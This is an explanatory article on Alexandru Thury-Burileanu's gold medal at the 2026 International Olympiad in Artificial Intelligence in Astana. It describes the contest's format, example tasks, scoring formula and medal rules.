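# Alexandru Burileanu's gold medal at the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

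## What did Alexandru Burileanu win, and what is the contest?

Alexandru Thury-Burileanu, a student from Constanța, Romania, won a gold medal at the third International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) in Astana, Kazakhstan, in August 2026. The IOAI is a yearly contest for secondary school students. Burileanu attends the "Mircea cel Bătrân" National College, a high school. He came 19th in the world and ahead of every other Romanian, according to *Mircistul Alexandru Thury-Burileanu, medaliat cu aur la Olimpiada de Inteligență Artificială* (Sîrbu, 2026), a Radio România Constanța report. His seven teammates also won medals, two of them gold.

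Burileanu won the gold medal in August 2026. The contest ran from 2 to 8 August, and the schedule on IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*, the official page for the event, lists the awards ceremony on the afternoon of 7 August. Gorjeanul's *Opt medalii obținute de elevii români la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială* (2026) reported the Romanian team's eight medals on 8 August, and Dumitrescu's *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (2026) named Burileanu among the three gold medallists on 10 August. The win is sometimes dated to October because Sîrbu's report appeared on 7 October. The confusion is understandable, since that report gives no date for the contest and ends with Burileanu coming home from it, although the teams had left Astana two months earlier.

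Burileanu's medal is better supported than his reported 19th place. Sîrbu credits the story and photograph to the Dan Voiculescu Foundation for the Development of Romania, a private foundation, rather than to the IOAI's list of results. Dobran (2026), in *Elev român, medalie de aur la Olimpiada de Inteligență Artificială*, put Burileanu in the world's top 20, but that article came out about an hour and a half before Sîrbu's on the same day and may well rest on the same material. The placing is consistent with a gold medal. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* (2026), a press release about the Philippine team, counts 37 gold medals, 73 silver and 110 bronze, so a student in 19th place would be exactly in the middle of the gold medallists. This doesn't confirm the placing, so 19th is best treated as a reported placing.

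Artem Gorokhov of Russia ranked first, followed by Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China, according to *IOAI 2026* (Safin, 2026), a report from the host country. The Russian site a-ai.ru also names Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from St Petersburg, as the overall winner.

### From Burgas to Astana

The IOAI began in Bulgaria, where Elena Marinova, Lora Dineva, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka founded it through the LERAI Foundation. Marinova chairs the IOAI's international board. The first edition took place in Burgas from 9 to 15 August 2024. *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, reports over 200 participants in 40 teams. Other counts give slightly under 200 students from 32 countries and territories.

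Unlike the contest Burileanu entered, that first one, in Burgas, awarded gold to teams. NTU Singapore's *Singapore teams clinch two Gold awards in inaugural International Olympiad in AI* (2024) describes both of Singapore's gold medals as team medals. The next year's contest, in Beijing, ranked individuals. NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) reports that two Singaporean students placed second and third among 284 contestants. There is therefore little history to compare a 2026 gold medal with.

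The contest grew from 32 countries and territories in 2024 to 63 in 2025 and 108 in 2026. Financial assistance is probably part of the reason. When registration for Astana closed, IOAI announced assistance for 40 countries and territories, more than double the previous year's number. In the slides for IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), held on 30 June, the organisers also divided 131 accredited countries and territories by the 193 member states of the United Nations to get 68%. That percentage is slightly too high, because the slides' list of registered entrants includes Hong Kong, Macau, Puerto Rico and the Isle of Man, which are not UN members.

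The IOAI is no longer small compared with older science olympiads. *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Education, lists 440 participants from 95 countries for the IOAI, 375 from 97 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (a programming contest), 363 from 92 for chemistry and 666 from 117 for mathematics. The IOAI is this large partly because each country can enter two teams of up to four students, though the second team pays a higher fee and must be selected in a similar way to the first. Romania sent eight students, the maximum.

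The Times of Central Asia reported that the IOAI had planned to hold the 2026 contest in Abu Dhabi but moved it to Astana in March because of developments in the Middle East. According to Safin, the Kazakh organisers, led by the country's federation for competitive programming, had four months to prepare. UNESCO was the event's patron, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the opening. The IOAI has scheduled the next contest for 4 to 10 July 2027 in Singapore, where Nanyang Technological University and the national programme AI Singapore will host it jointly.

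### Three contests in one week

The olympiad consists of three competitions, which IOAI's *Contest Rules* lists as the Individual Contest, the Team Challenge and the GAITE Contest.

Burileanu won gold in the Individual Contest, the only one of the olympiad's three contests that counts for medals. Each student works alone for six hours on 4 August and six on 6 August, and the two days' scores are added together. According to The Times of Central Asia, the first day developed themes from practice tasks the students had received a month earlier, and the second was to have three new problems.

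The Team Challenge is a group event with its own awards, and it doesn't affect who receives a medal. Its form changes from year to year. In Burgas the teams used AI tools to make a cover and a video for a pop song. In Astana they programmed robots from the company Galbot. Under the plan in the June slides, every team would compete in a simulation on 3 August, and the ten best would then practise on real robots for a final on 7 August. Safin reports that New Zealand won the award for the best demonstration.

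GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment) is an easier version of the Individual Contest for countries and territories with little history in the science olympiads. The June slides define it as the IOAI competition "+ hints". Its entrants have their own scoreboard and receive different awards instead of medals.

### How many students took part

Counts of participants in Astana differ, and GAITE explains much of the difference. The exact counts range from the Singaporean ministry's 440 to 473 students from 108 countries, the figure in *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by TÜBİTAK, Turkey's state research council. Several sources give larger, rounder numbers, including the city government's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026) on astana.kz and The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad, winning eight medals*.

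| Source | People | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| IOAI, when registration closed | more than 120 teams | 103 |
| IOAI, 30 June | no figure | 106 |
| astana.kz | more than 500 students | 106 |
| Safin | around 500, with mentors and jury | 106 |
| The Next Web | around 500 competitors | 108 |
| TÜBİTAK | 473 students | 108 |
| AlphaGalileo | 466 competitors | 108 |
| Singapore's Ministry of Education | 440 participants | 95 |

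The figures in the right-hand column differ mostly because they date from different times. The figure of 103 dates from the close of registration. By 30 June the organisers' list had 106 names, some in red because of problems with their registration, and reports after the contest mostly give 108. Timing does not explain the ministry's figure of 95.

Judging by the medal counts, it is very likely that 440 students sat the Individual Contest and that the figure of 466 includes 26 more who entered GAITE. Roughly the top half of the Individual Contest wins a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3. The Philippine release lists 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes, a total of 220, which is exactly half of 440. Half of 466 would be 233. Dividing 220 in the same ratio gives 36.7, 73.3 and 110, which round to the numbers awarded. IOAI scheduled the two contests for the same hours in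 the same room, so an observer would have had no reason to count the two groups separately.

This is an inference from arithmetic, and a published headcount for GAITE would settle it. The country counts fit it less well than the student counts. If 95 of the 108 delegations sat the Individual Contest, the other 13 entered only GAITE, and 26 students would be two per delegation. Yet the June slides show only seven countries and territories with GAITE accreditation. That number may have risen by August, since the slides also include a contact for national organisers who want to switch between the two contests. There was a similar gap in Beijing, where NTU Singapore counted 284 contestants and broader counts gave 310 students.

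TÜBİTAK's seven extra students remain unexplained. The usual reason for a discrepancy of that size would be that some students registered but did not compete. Safin's figure of 500 cannot be right if it includes mentors and jury, as Safin says it does. Every team must bring an adult leader, so 108 delegations mean at least 108 leaders, which together with 466 students makes at least 574 people. As a rounded-up count of students alone, 500 is only imprecise.

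Burileanu's 19th place is in the top 4.3% of a field of 440 and the top 4.1% of a field of 466, so the choice of field makes little difference. The field of 440 is the correct one to use because the GAITE entrants were on another scoreboard.

### What it means to train a model

Contestants in the Individual Contest mostly train models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to example data rather than from rules written by hand.

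Take a pizzeria that wants to tell its customers how long a delivery will take. The owner could write the rule himself: ten minutes to bake, then four for every kilometre. But the pizzeria also has records of 1,000 past orders, each with the distance and the time it took, and a model can make use of them. A very simple one has this form:

minutes = a + b × kilometres

Here a and b are adjustable numbers, and training is the search for good values. Suppose the search starts from the owner's guess, with a = 10 and b = 4. For an address three kilometres away, the model predicts 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 minutes. According to the records, this order took 28 minutes, six more than predicted, so the training procedure raises a and b slightly. It adjusts them up or down for each of the other orders too, and goes through the records repeatedly until the average error stops shrinking. A larger model could also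 use the hour, the weather and the street, and would have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, but the procedure would be broadly the same.

Testing the model on the 1,000 orders it learned from would not show how good it is. A program could store all those orders and look up the right time for each. Its average error would be zero, but it would be useless for tomorrow's customer in a street where the pizzeria has never delivered.

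The remedy is to set some of the records aside before training. Say the pizzeria fits the model to 800 orders, the training data, and keeps back the other 200, the test data. If the model is off by an average of three minutes on the training data and four on the test data, it has learned something that applies to new cases. If it is off by zero minutes on the training data and fifteen on the test data, it has mostly memorised. Specialists call this overfitting, and much of the skill in the field goes into avoiding it.

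Contestants at the IOAI receive training data, write code to fit a model, and are judged on how well the model does on test data. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, by contrast, students design efficient algorithms for exactly stated problems, and a program can be simply correct. A model that predicts a pizzeria's delivery times can't be correct in that way. A contestant who has cut the average error to four minutes might get it down to three, or might spend two of the six hours trying and find no improvement, so deciding when to stop is part of the work.

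A model can also output a series of moves. The Times of Central Asia describes a practice task for Astana in which students trained a model to steer a delivery robot, which had to pick up a package and bring it to the right place. Burileanu's first experiments were similar. Sîrbu reports that at the age of 11, after watching videos online, he tried to write programs that could learn to play video games by themselves.

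## What do the contestants have to solve?

Burileanu had twelve hours in Astana to work on six tasks, three on each day of the Individual Contest. The task count comes from the IOAI (2026) rules for the AI Models Track, a separate competition in which AI systems attempt the students' tasks. In a typical task, the student receives data and a baseline, which is a simple reference solution, and has to write a program that outperforms it.

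### From the at-home round to the contest hall

The three tasks that students do at home before the contest don't count towards the medals. In 2025, the organisers asked contestants to complete them individually and gave each team an account for using graphics processors (GPUs), chips that speed up training by doing many calculations at once (IOAI, 2025). Team leaders could offer hints, but the organisers strongly discouraged them from sharing full solutions.

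IOAI scheduled the at-home round for 1 to 15 July 2026, but The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) reported that the students had a month. Both may be right, because students who received the tasks on 1 July could submit answers for two weeks and then had almost three more weeks to study the problems before the first contest day.

That study helps because the first contest day continues the at-home tasks, though sometimes only loosely. In IOAI's archive of the 2025 tasks, the second at-home task was about forecasting weather from satellite data, and its counterpart in Beijing was about counting chickens. The community-run list *awesome ioai tasks* describes a closer link in 2024. At home, students had to compute useful inputs for a fixed model from data in which each example was a grid of numbers. In Burgas they had to do this again with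 different data and a different model, which had to predict a category in one round and a number in the other. Another at-home task was to train a language model on enciphered text in an unknown language, and in Burgas students had to extend a similar model to recognise two more classes. Students could not have solved either Burgas task with their code from home alone, but understanding why it worked gave them a head start.

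IOAI's *Schedule* lists a mandatory two-hour practice session in Astana at 07:30 on 3 August, before the opening ceremony. In Beijing, under the rules of IOAI (2025), the session took 90 minutes and did not affect scores. It was meant to let students get used to the hall and the computer system, and it was also when they could ask to bring their own keyboards.

On both contest days, 4 and 6 August, the team leaders could start translating the tasks at 06:00. The students had to arrive between 08:00 and 08:30 and worked from 09:00 to 15:00. Under the 2025 rules, the leaders gave up their phones during the translation session and could not add hints to the text. Each student had the official English version on screen and any translations on paper. Students who found a task unclear could write to the Scientific Committee, which wanted yes-or-no questions. It could refuse to answer questions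 about things a contestant ought to know.

The day between the two rounds included a visit to Astana's AI centre, Alem.ai, a UNESCO session on AI ethics, and the final of a football tournament. Each contest day had an hour-long debriefing in the evening.

### The workstation and the permitted tools

Under IOAI's rules for Beijing, every student had an identical laptop and the use of a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory. Students reached the GPU through Bohrium, an online platform that also displayed the tasks and accepted solutions. They wrote their programs in Python, usually in a Jupyter notebook, a document that lets users run a program piece by piece and see each result before going on. The organisers monitored and recorded all screens.

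The students in Beijing could also put questions to GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. Each query could have at most 4,000 tokens, or pieces of text, which is roughly 3,000 English words. Three months earlier, the organisers had planned to offer the larger GPT-4o. IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) explained that students could use it to find bugs, improve code and ask questions, but that DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models were too powerful for an educational contest. All other chatbots and coding assistants were banned. A model like GPT-4o-mini is good at helping with error messages, but probably much less useful for finding the idea needed to solve a task.

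Students could use only a few websites: the documentation for Python and three of its most important libraries, an index of Python packages, a translation site, and Hugging Face, which hosts ready-made models. They could not log in, post anything or download models. The organisers had first planned to allow GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code, but removed both so that nobody could use them to bring in code from the at-home round. They also refused a request for access to the main online archive of AI papers, because some papers contain code that might give an unfair advantage and because they thought students would have too little time to read properly.

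The students in Beijing could use only the libraries, or collections of ready-made code, that the organisers provided. These were PyTorch for neural networks, scikit-learn for older methods and several libraries for text, images and tables. The organisers deliberately left out AutoML libraries, which try many models and settings automatically. Such a library can produce a decent model from a table of data with a few lines of code, so the contest would have tested little more than whether students knew how to use it.

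For Astana, IOAI kept the two six-hour days, Python and Jupyter. The practice session became half an hour longer, and the second day had three new tasks, whereas the 2025 rules allowed two or three. The organisers gathered the technical conditions in an appendix, with headings for the platform, libraries, language models, hardware, websites and limits on evaluation. The choice of GPT-4o-mini, the 4,000-token limit, the 24 GB of memory and the exact lists of websites and libraries date from 2025, and any of them may have changed.

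Each student in 2026 probably had the use of one GPU. On the page *AI Model Track*, IOAI's organisers promised to run the AI systems' code on standard machines with one GPU at Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The track's rules call this environment "analogous" to that of the main competition.

Computing time limits what a student can try. In the *Call For Tasks* for the 2027 contest, IOAI's organisers ask for tasks that run in under ten minutes on a T4, an older type of GPU. Contestants have six hours for three tasks, an average of two hours each. If each run takes the full ten minutes, a student can do at most twelve runs per task, one after another.

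### The syllabus

IOAI (2025) divides the syllabus for 2026 into four areas:

- Classical machine learning covers Python programming, the handling of data, and methods such as linear regression (the pizzeria's formula for delivery times is an example) and decision trees.
- Neural networks and deep learning covers models made of many layers of simple adjustable units, and the methods for training them.
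- Computer vision covers recognising what is in an image, finding and outlining objects, and generating new images.
- Language and audio processing covers sorting and translating text, predicting the next word, and working with recorded speech.

The syllabus labels each topic "theory", "practice" or "both". Practice dominates, especially in vision, where nine of the ten topics are practical only. For example, IOAI expects contestants to know when and how to use Adam, a common training procedure, but doesn't require them to explain all its inner workings. Only one topic, underfitting and overfitting, is purely theoretical. Overfitting is the pizzeria's problem of a model that memorises old orders. The balance may shift in 2027, since the organisers have asked for more theoretical tasks, including some for pen and paper.

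The syllabus excludes any topic it doesn't list, which makes the delivery robot from the 2026 at-home round a borderline case. The usual way to train a program to steer is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries moves and receives a reward for good ones. The syllabus doesn't list this method, although the organisers' June slides include it among the subjects for technical preparation. A student who has examples of good routes can also train the robot to imitate them, which is well within the syllabus.

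### Finding one animal among 1,400

Another at-home task in 2026 was a version of the game Twenty Questions. According to The Times of Central Asia, the program had to identify a hidden animal from roughly 1,400 possibilities by asking at most 15 yes-or-no questions.

A simple first attempt is to go through the list, asking "Is it a badger?", then "Is it a beaver?", and so on. Each question rules out only one animal, so 15 questions are enough to identify the right one in only about 1% of games.

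A much better question asks about a property that half of the remaining animals share. The first answer then leaves 700 animals, the second 350, and so on. Ten questions can distinguish only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, animals, which is too few. Eleven can distinguish 2¹¹, or 2,048, so eleven perfect questions are always enough, with four left over.

Real questions rarely divide the animals so evenly. Suppose the program is unlucky and every answer leaves it with the larger group, a fraction p of the animals it had before. After 15 questions the number left is

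1,400 × p¹⁵

If p is 0.6, this comes to about 0.7, so the program has found its animal. If p is 0.7, between six and seven animals remain and the program has to guess. The cutoff is close to 0.62. The questions therefore have to stay fairly balanced, though not perfectly, to the end, when the candidates may be five kinds of antelope that few questions can distinguish.

To pick good questions, the program needs the answer to each one for every animal. With 200 possible questions, that makes a table of 280,000 answers. Nobody can write that by hand in a few weeks, but a language model could fill it in. Some entries would be wrong, and others would be debatable, such as whether a hippopotamus lives on land. If the program eliminates every animal whose entry disagrees with the answer it receives, a single bad entry can lose the game. Even if 97% of the entries are right, the hidden animal remains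 after all 15 questions in only 63% of games.

A stronger solution keeps every animal as a candidate and gives each one a probability. After every answer, the program multiplies an animal's probability by 0.97 if the table agrees with the answer and by 0.03 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose the hidden animal is an otter, the only other likely candidate is a beaver, and the two are equally likely. If a wrong entry in the table then counts against the otter, the beaver leads by 97% to 3%. One more question that separates the two, with correct entries this time, makes them equally likely again, and another raises the otter to 97%. The four spare questions let the program recover from mistakes like this.

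### Giving hints to a language model

In Concepts, the third task of the first day in Beijing, the student's program gives hints and a large language model guesses the target word. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), an unofficial write-up from an IOAI solution repository, summarises the rules. The program gets a list of permitted hints, including Box, Weapon, Society and Fire, and a list of words the model can choose from, one of which is the target. It must produce four sequences of up to ten hints each. The model then returns its ten best guesses, and the score depends on how confidently it has found the target.

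This is difficult because the guesser runs on the judges' server. The student's program may use only much smaller language models, with under a billion adjustable numbers, to predict how the guesser will respond to a hint.

Language models turn every word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. This makes it easy to find the hints closest in meaning to the target, but a hint that is close to the target can be even closer to another word. Say the guesser can choose between candle, volcano, sword and cannon, and the target is cannon. The invented numbers below show how well two hints fit each word, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the product of the two numbers.

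| Word | Fire | Weapon | Fire and Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| candle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| volcano | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| sword | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| cannon | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |

If a guesser divides its confidence in proportion to these numbers, the hint Fire alone gives cannon 21% (0.50 out of 2.35), well behind candle and volcano. Weapon alone gives it 44%, behind sword. Both hints together put cannon first, with 75% (0.400 out of 0.535).

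A strong solution therefore selects hints that separate the target from its rivals, and scores each hint by what it adds to the ones already chosen. It can't try every sequence of ten hints, because a list of 100 allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ of them. A workable shortcut is to find the best first hint, then the best second hint to go with it, and so on, which takes at most 955 trials (100 + 99 + … + 91). In each trial, a small language model stands in for the guesser.

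The shortcut can miss the best combination. It can also overfit, because after hundreds of trials the program may have found hints that suit the small model's peculiarities but do little to help the real guesser. One protection is to use two different small models and keep only the hints that work with both.

The write-up presents solutions in order of score, starting with one credited to Australia and Brazil that earned about 16 out of 100 points.

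### Zebras, giraffes and a hydrant

The 2024 image task shows how a small change in the question can defeat a solution prepared at home. *awesome ioai tasks* describes both versions as using SDXL-mini, a model that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. At home, the students had to make it draw a zebra when given a prompt for a giraffe, and vice versa. They could change the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, but not the prompts. The natural test is how often the right animal appears.

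Most people would first think of training the model further on photographs of zebras labelled "giraffe" and photographs of giraffes labelled "zebra". This may work, but it is slow. Each training step also changes weights that the model uses for other subjects, so it may start to generate horses with stripes.

There is a much shorter way. A model of this kind begins by looking up each word of the prompt in a table, where the word has its own row of numbers. The rest of the model works only with the row and never with the word itself. With just two numbers per word (real models have hundreds), the table might contain these rows:

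| Word | Row before | Row after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.1 |
| giraffe | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.9 |

After the swap, the model handles "zebra" exactly as it used to handle "giraffe". The change requires no training or photographs and doesn't affect prompts that contain neither word. Swapping rare words is a little more awkward because the table may split them over several rows.

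In Burgas, the model had to add a hydrant whenever the prompt asked for a cow, while keeping the cow in the picture. The swap doesn't work here, because it would produce a hydrant and no cow. Contestants could quickly try averaging the rows for the two words next. But the average may not represent both objects, and the model might draw only one of them, or a blend such as a bright red animal.

A better solution uses the model's existing ability to draw the scene when prompted. The part of the model that reads the prompt turns "a cow next to a hydrant" into a set of numbers. The student can save these numbers and then briefly train that part to produce the same ones for "a cow". To protect everything else, the training data should also include ordinary prompts such as "a horse" or "a street", each with its original numbers as the target. Students who had learned at home that the picture depends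 on the numbers behind the words were closer to this idea than those who had only learned to swap two rows.

### How this differs from an informatics olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants have five hours a day for three tasks. The 2025 rules divide every task into subtasks, each worth part of the points, and a grading system runs the contestant's program on a series of test cases. For example, if the task is to find the shortest route between two towns and that route is 40 km long, a program that finds a 41 km route fails the test case. Some tasks give partial credit for nearly optimal answers, but most do not.

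A model at the IOAI is never simply correct, so contestants have to work differently than they would in informatics. An informatics contestant can often prove that a method always finds the shortest route before writing any code, and once the program has full marks there is nothing left to gain. At the IOAI, even the Scientific Committee describes its own solutions as "(almost) optimal", and a contestant may beat them. Contestants also can't prove in advance that brightening the images will help a model count chickens, so they have to try it and measure the result.

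Contestants can also misread their scores. In Beijing, students saw a provisional score after each submission, based on validation data, but the final score came from separate test data. Suppose a student tries 20 versions of a model on 400 validation examples, and the true accuracy of every version is 80%. Chance alone typically shifts each measured accuracy by about two percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest score will be close to 84%, and the student who picks that version will think the last few changes improved the model. Careful contestants distrust small gains and prefer changes they have a reason to expect will work.

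IOAI's *Call For Tasks* also lists "hammer resistance" as a criterion, which means that standard methods or sheer computing power should not easily solve a task. The organisers also want tasks that need several insights and that reward a student who finds only some of them. Concepts fits this description well. The insights are to choose hints close to the target, to compare the target with its rivals, and to check the hints on a second model, and each can earn points without the next.

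National teams train for this kind of work. Miranda's *IOAI Philippines 2026 NLP Lecture*, for the Philippine team, splits it into four steps called RICE: read the problem, implement the baseline, check for errors and enhance the solution. In its practice problem, students have to get answers out of a language model that is missing the table that turns words into numbers, the first layer and the part that turns numbers back into words.

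The third step probably separates strong contestants from the rest. A model that counts too few chickens may be missing overlapping birds, dark birds, or birds at the edge of the picture. Each fault needs a different fix, but the average error doesn't show which fault it is, so the student has to look at the pictures the model gets wrong.

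## How is the score worked out, and who gets gold?

The IOAI converts the result of each task to a normalised score, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best known result is 100. The maximum total for the six tasks in Astana was therefore 600. According to The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026), the tasks included putting audio sequences in order, predicting a robot's next action and finding the point where AI-generated text begins. Judges might measure one of these by the share of correct answers and another by the distance from the right spot, so the raw results could not simply be added up.

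The details below come from IOAI's rules for the 2025 contest in Beijing. The medal rule evidently still applied in Astana, because the 2026 medal counts fit it exactly. The scoring formula may have changed a little, but the basic method remained, since the rules for the AI Models Track (IOAI, 2026) also scale each task to the top score.

### From a raw result to points

The formula is

normalised score = (result − baseline) ÷ (top − baseline) × 100

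The top is whichever is greater: the best raw result of any contestant, or 0.9 times the result of the Scientific Committee's own solution.

Here is an invented example. In a task scored by accuracy, the baseline gets 0.60 of the answers right, the committee's solution 0.95 and the best contestant 0.90. Since 0.9 × 0.95 is only 0.855, the best contestant sets the top. A student whose model reaches 0.81 then gets

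(0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) × 100 = 70 points

The scale is linear, so each extra percentage point of accuracy earns 3.3 points. Going from 0.88 to 0.89 earns as much as going from 0.61 to 0.62, although it is usually much harder. If a task has several subtasks, each contributes part of the 100 points, and the judges round the sum to two decimal places.

A result of 0.54 in the same task would score −20. Presumably the judges count that as zero, though the 2025 rules set no minimum score. The formula also works only for measures where higher is better. If students are counting chickens and the measure is the average error, the error first has to be converted into a score that rises as the error falls. Otherwise 0.9 times the committee's error would be a harder target than the committee's own result.

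### A scale that depends on the other contestants

The points for the student with 0.81 also depend on the best contestant's result. In the table, only that result changes, while the baseline stays at 0.60 and the committee's solution at 0.95.

| Best contestant | Top of the scale | Points for 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.855 | 82.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 70.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 60.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 52.5 |

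In the first row, the committee's solution sets the top of the scale, so no contestant gets 100 points. Including that solution prevents a weak result from earning full marks when a task is too hard for everyone. If the best contestant reached only 0.70, they would get 100 points without the committee's solution in the scale, but they get 39 under the actual rule.

The protection fails when the baseline is strong. If the baseline is 0.88, the committee's 0.855 is below the bottom of the scale and has no effect. A contestant who reaches 0.89 then gets 100 points for a gain of one percentage point, provided nobody else does better. The task authors can avoid this by choosing a weaker baseline or a different measure.

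The formula never changes the order of the students within a single task, but one student's result can change the order of two other students' totals. Suppose Ana has 0.81 in the task above and Victor has 0.75, which gives them 70 and 50 points. In another task Ana has 40 points and Victor has 56, so Ana leads by 110 to 106 overall. If a third student then reaches a perfect 1.00 in the first task, Ana's 70 points become 52.5 and Victor's 50 become 37.5, so Victor leads by 93.5 to 92.5.

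This is awkward, but only contestants with close scores can change places this way. AI systems could have made the effect much larger, but their track has a separate scale and ranking. Fixing the top of the scale in advance would also cause problems. The organisers would have to guess how good a solution is possible, and contestants sometimes do better than the committee. The organisers would then have to either cap the best students at 100 or let one task count for more than the others.

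The winner needn't be near 600 points, because different students may be best at different tasks. In 2024, though, a team called Letovo won the scientific round in Burgas with 99.04, while the second team, from Poland, had 75.93, according to IOAI's *2024 Results & awards*. If the 2024 scale worked in the same way, Letovo must have had the best or nearly the best result in almost every task.

### Why the final score comes from hidden data

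During the contest in Beijing, students could see their own results on the validation data, the baseline, and the best result so far. A student at 0.81 who saw a best of 0.82 might reasonably move on to another task, while a best of 0.95 would mean that somebody had found an idea the student had missed. Students couldn't see each other's scores or the ranking, although people outside the hall could follow the whole leaderboard live.

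The final score comes from test data that the students never see, because they could otherwise learn the answers from the scoreboard. Suppose the validation data consist of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a student with no model answers yes to every one and gets an accuracy of 0.50. The student then changes the first answer to no and submits again. If the accuracy rises to 0.51, the right answer is no, and if it falls to 0.49, the right answer is yes. After about 100 submissions the student has a perfect visible score, but would still be guessing on the hidden data and get about 0.50, which is below the baseline.

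A limit on submissions makes this much less useful, since with ten submissions the student would learn only nine answers. The technical appendix for Astana has an item on evaluation limits, which probably covers how often students could submit, how long each run could take, or both. Trying to access the test data directly counts as cheating and can lead to disqualification.

Honest students can also do well on the visible data and badly on the hidden data. They may try many versions and keep the one with the highest visible score, which may be highest only by luck, as in the earlier example of 20 models with the same true accuracy. They may also tune a model to a quirk of the validation data. If most of the visible chicken photographs come from one sunny farm, a correction for harsh shadows will raise the visible score but may make the count less accurate on cloudy days. On the scale from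 0.60 to 0.90, a student who expects 0.84 but scores 0.78 gets 60 points instead of 80.

After the contest, the organisers in Beijing gave each team leader the students' raw and normalised test scores on paper. They recommended that teams not share the scores with each other until the closing ceremony.

Only the team leader could appeal. Appeals for both days were due by 11:00 on 7 August 2025, and the International Jury decided them. The regulations by IOAI (2025) describe the jury as usually five people, mostly from the Scientific Committee, who also score the solutions and produce the ranked list. An appeal can lower a score as well as raise it, and it may also affect students who never appealed. If the jury accepts a lost submission of 0.93 in the task above, the top score rises from 0.90 to 0.93, and the student with 0.81 falls from 70 points to 64.

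Technical failures have a quicker remedy. A student whose computer froze in Beijing could ask for extra time, but had to ask immediately and use it as soon as the others stopped working.

### Who gets a medal

The 1:2:3 ratio of gold, silver and bronze follows from three cut-offs, which the 2025 rules define by shares of the field:

- The gold cut-off is the highest score that gives gold to at least one-twelfth of the contestants.
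- The silver cut-off is the highest score that gives gold or silver to at least a quarter.
- The bronze cut-off is the highest score that gives a medal of any kind to at least half.

Anyone who takes part on one or both of the two days counts as a contestant. In the medal rules, "at least" means that fractions round up and that students who tie at a cut-off all get the better medal.

For the 440 contestants in Astana, these cut-offs give exactly the 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes that the students won. Unless contestants tied at a cut-off, those medal counts are possible only with 439 or 440 contestants.

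The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) divides its medals in the same way. For its 2025 contest, the IOI lists 330 contestants, with 28 golds, 55 silvers and 82 bronzes, matching the three shares exactly. It lists cut-offs of 438.30 points out of 600 for gold, 338.01 for silver and 252.00 for bronze. The reports from Astana include neither the IOAI's cut-offs nor Burileanu's total, though the 2025 rules required the organisers to publish the full scoreboard on the official website. The IOI figures are a poor basis for estimating them because, unlike IOAI scores, IOI scores don't depend on how well the best contestant did.

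Because gold goes to a share of the contestants, the number of golds also grows with the field, whatever its standard. NTU Singapore counted 284 contestants in Beijing, which would have meant 24 golds, 13 fewer than in Astana. If many of the extra students in Astana came from countries new to the contest, gold may have become somewhat easier for a well-prepared student to win. A student in 19th place would have won gold in either year.

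### What 19th place means

If the reported placing is right, 18 students finished ahead of Burileanu and 421 behind him. He could have finished 18 places lower and still won gold.

His medal depends much less on luck than his exact place does. Suppose a task has 1,000 hidden test examples and a student's model has a true accuracy of 0.81. The measured accuracy would typically shift by about 1.2 percentage points depending on which examples the organisers chose, or four points on the scale from 0.60 to 0.90. Over six such tasks, the total would typically shift by about ten points. Some of this cancels out because all the students face the same examples, so a hard set lowers everyone's score.

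The informatics cut-offs give a rough idea of how many places a ten-point difference might make. The 55 silver medallists there fell within a range of about 100 points, so ten points amounted to five or six places. If the totals in Astana were similarly close, Burileanu might have come 14th or 24th with the same models but different test examples. Losing the gold medal would have taken a much larger drop in score, such as from one task going badly wrong.

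### Honourable mentions, trophies and Telegram's cups

A contestant without a medal receives an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the field scored higher. In a field of 440, this means placing 220th or better on one day, so a student who came 150th on the first day and 350th on the second would qualify. IOAI's *USA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Team Members Earned 3 Silver Medals* (2025) reports one honourable mention for the American team in Beijing, alongside three silvers and three bronzes. GAITE also gives honourable mentions, and its Level One, Two and Three awards are given in the same proportions as the medals.

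The three students with the highest totals also receive trophies for first, second and third place. In Astana, Gorokhov, Beketov and Shao took these places, so Burileanu, who came 19th, received a medal but no trophy.

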